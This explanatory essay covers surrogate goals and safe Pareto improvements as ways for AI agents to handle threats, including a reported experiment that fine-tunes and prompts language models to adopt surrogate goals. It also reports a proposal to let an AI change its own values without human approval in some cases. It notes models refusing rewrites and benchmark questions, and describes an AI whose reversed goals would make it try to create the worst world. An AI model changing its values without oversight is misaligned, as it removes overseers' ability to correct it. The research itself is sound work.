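Even if a surrogate goal improves on Bob's usual way of handling threats, it doesn't follow that he should use one, because he might do better still with something else, such as an agent that refuses all threats. DiGiovanni attributes this objection to Oesterheld, one of the inventors of SPIs. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, an SPI leaves everybody better off than if their representatives had played the original game, however they played it, but not necessarily better off than under every other arrangement they might have made.

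One reply is to separate the two decisions. Bob first adopts the surrogate goal, then lets the agent choose its other commitments, which may include refusing all threats. The surrogate goal adds to those commitments instead of competing with them. Another reply is to find changes that improve on any original strategy, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do with renegotiation.

Their proof assumes that all parties commit independently and can check how the others would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the algorithms is flawed because it offers a fallback even to parties that have become more aggressive. Adding a condition to the offer would probably be enough to fix this, but nobody had confirmed that when the agenda appeared in April 2026. The parties might also insist on different SPIs, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. The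 fallback result only partly solves this, because they can still fail to agree on anything better.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but isn't confident enough to leave the matter to them. An early decision could rule SPIs out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The organisation suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. It is also building tests of whether models understand SPIs, but says in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it has very few people to work on the agenda.

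### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on giving language models surrogate goals. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours, and a surrogate threat in which the coercer burns the same amount of its own money. It also has a pointless threat to spend money on something irrelevant, like baking pineapple pizzas. The model must advise the target whether to give in.

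The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on examples, so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** One prompt asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second prompt asks the model to rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat. A third asks for a response to the rewritten text, without mentioning surrogate goals.
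- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The three-step procedure has a built-in safeguard because the model that makes the final decision is never told that the real threat was harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, that model's answers must follow the same pattern as before.

Oesterheld and colleagues scored each method by comparing how often a model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results, so a perfect score would be zero. With only 20 answers per scenario, chance alone would produce differences. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in each time, two sets of its answers would have an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers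 subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, which made some scores negative. A true score of 0.001 would correspond to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning scored best, the three-step method scored slightly lower, and prompting scored much lower. The order was the same across the models tested, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-step method yielded answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and did not make models noticeably more likely to give in to pointless threats. Prompting altered responses to ordinary threats considerably, and its effect on responses to pointless threats varied by model.

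A model with this surrogate goal might also try to stop people burning money when nobody is threatening anyone. The researchers checked this with 1,216 other scenarios, including some in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 per cent when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent.

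Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Prompting also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. Because of these side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, although fine-tuning matched the original responses slightly better.

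In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspect the models learned this from their training text. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless they get $100, the other person probably has a reason to want to prevent it. A model that gives in to everything would pass the main test without having a surrogate goal, so the researchers told the models never to give in to threats that don't harm the user. Other models had seemed inclined never to give in, so the instructions also said that giving in is sometimes rational. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models would give in without such instructions.

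A model that gives in to pointless threats may also be easy to exploit, because a threatener would need few resources and wouldn't have to find out what the model's user cares about.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned them in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Today's models are much more capable and may need less help to follow an instruction about surrogate goals. The experiment tested only the target, which could only give in or refuse. No coercer had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money was. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could directly measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

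### Hiding what the agent cares about

A surrogate goal works only if coercers know about it. Bob could instead keep them from finding out what he values. Suppose Alice knows that he cares about one of ten things, but not which. If he would give in 80 per cent of the time to a threat against the right one, a threat against a random one will succeed 8 per cent of the time. If carrying out the threat costs her $500, a demand for $1,000 is no longer worthwhile, because she needs a 33 per cent chance of success to break even. A demand for $10,000 is still worthwhile, because she needs only a 5 per cent chance. If she guesses wrong and carries out the threat, she may burn manuscripts that matter to somebody else.

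Bob would also have to avoid acting on his values where Alice could see. If he gives money to animal shelters, she can tell that he cares about animals. AI systems that can inspect each other's code may be unable to keep their values secret.

He might pretend to have a surrogate goal. If Alice believed him, she would threaten to burn money, and he could refuse without losing anything. But she might see through the pretence, as Baumann warns, or his refusals might reveal it. She would then go back to threatening animals.

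### Leaving out fates worse than death

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky proposes that an early AI should contain no description of outcomes people consider worse than death. He calls a risk of such outcomes hyperexistential. An AI with a complete account of human values would also have a description of the worst possible world, which is the most effective thing to threaten it with. A fault that reversed the AI's goals would be just as dangerous, because the AI would then try to create that world.

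Instead, he would give the AI limited tasks and have it avoid affecting the world in ways its operators haven't approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would label death and anything worse the same way, as "bad". An AI whose goals were reversed might still kill everyone, but it couldn't tell which outcomes were worse than death. A coercer therefore couldn't get more from it by threatening torture than by threatening death.

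The coercer might still choose torture if it took fewer resources, since the AI would mind both equally. She could also threaten the AI's operators, whose fears the proposal doesn't change. The proposal therefore protects against threats only to the extent that the AI itself controls what the coercer wants.

A reader on Arbital objects that such an AI would be indifferent between human extinction and something worse, and would have no reason to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The reader adds that how much this matters depends on how likely such choices are. They seem less likely for an AI with narrow tasks and close supervision, the only kind Yudkowsky has in mind, than for one that has to act alone in a war. Another reader doubts that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because finding out whether someone values being free of pain means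 comparing it with being in pain.

An AI with a surrogate goal would still know that some fates are worse than death and try to prevent them. A coercer who ignored the surrogate goal could therefore still threaten the AI with those fates.
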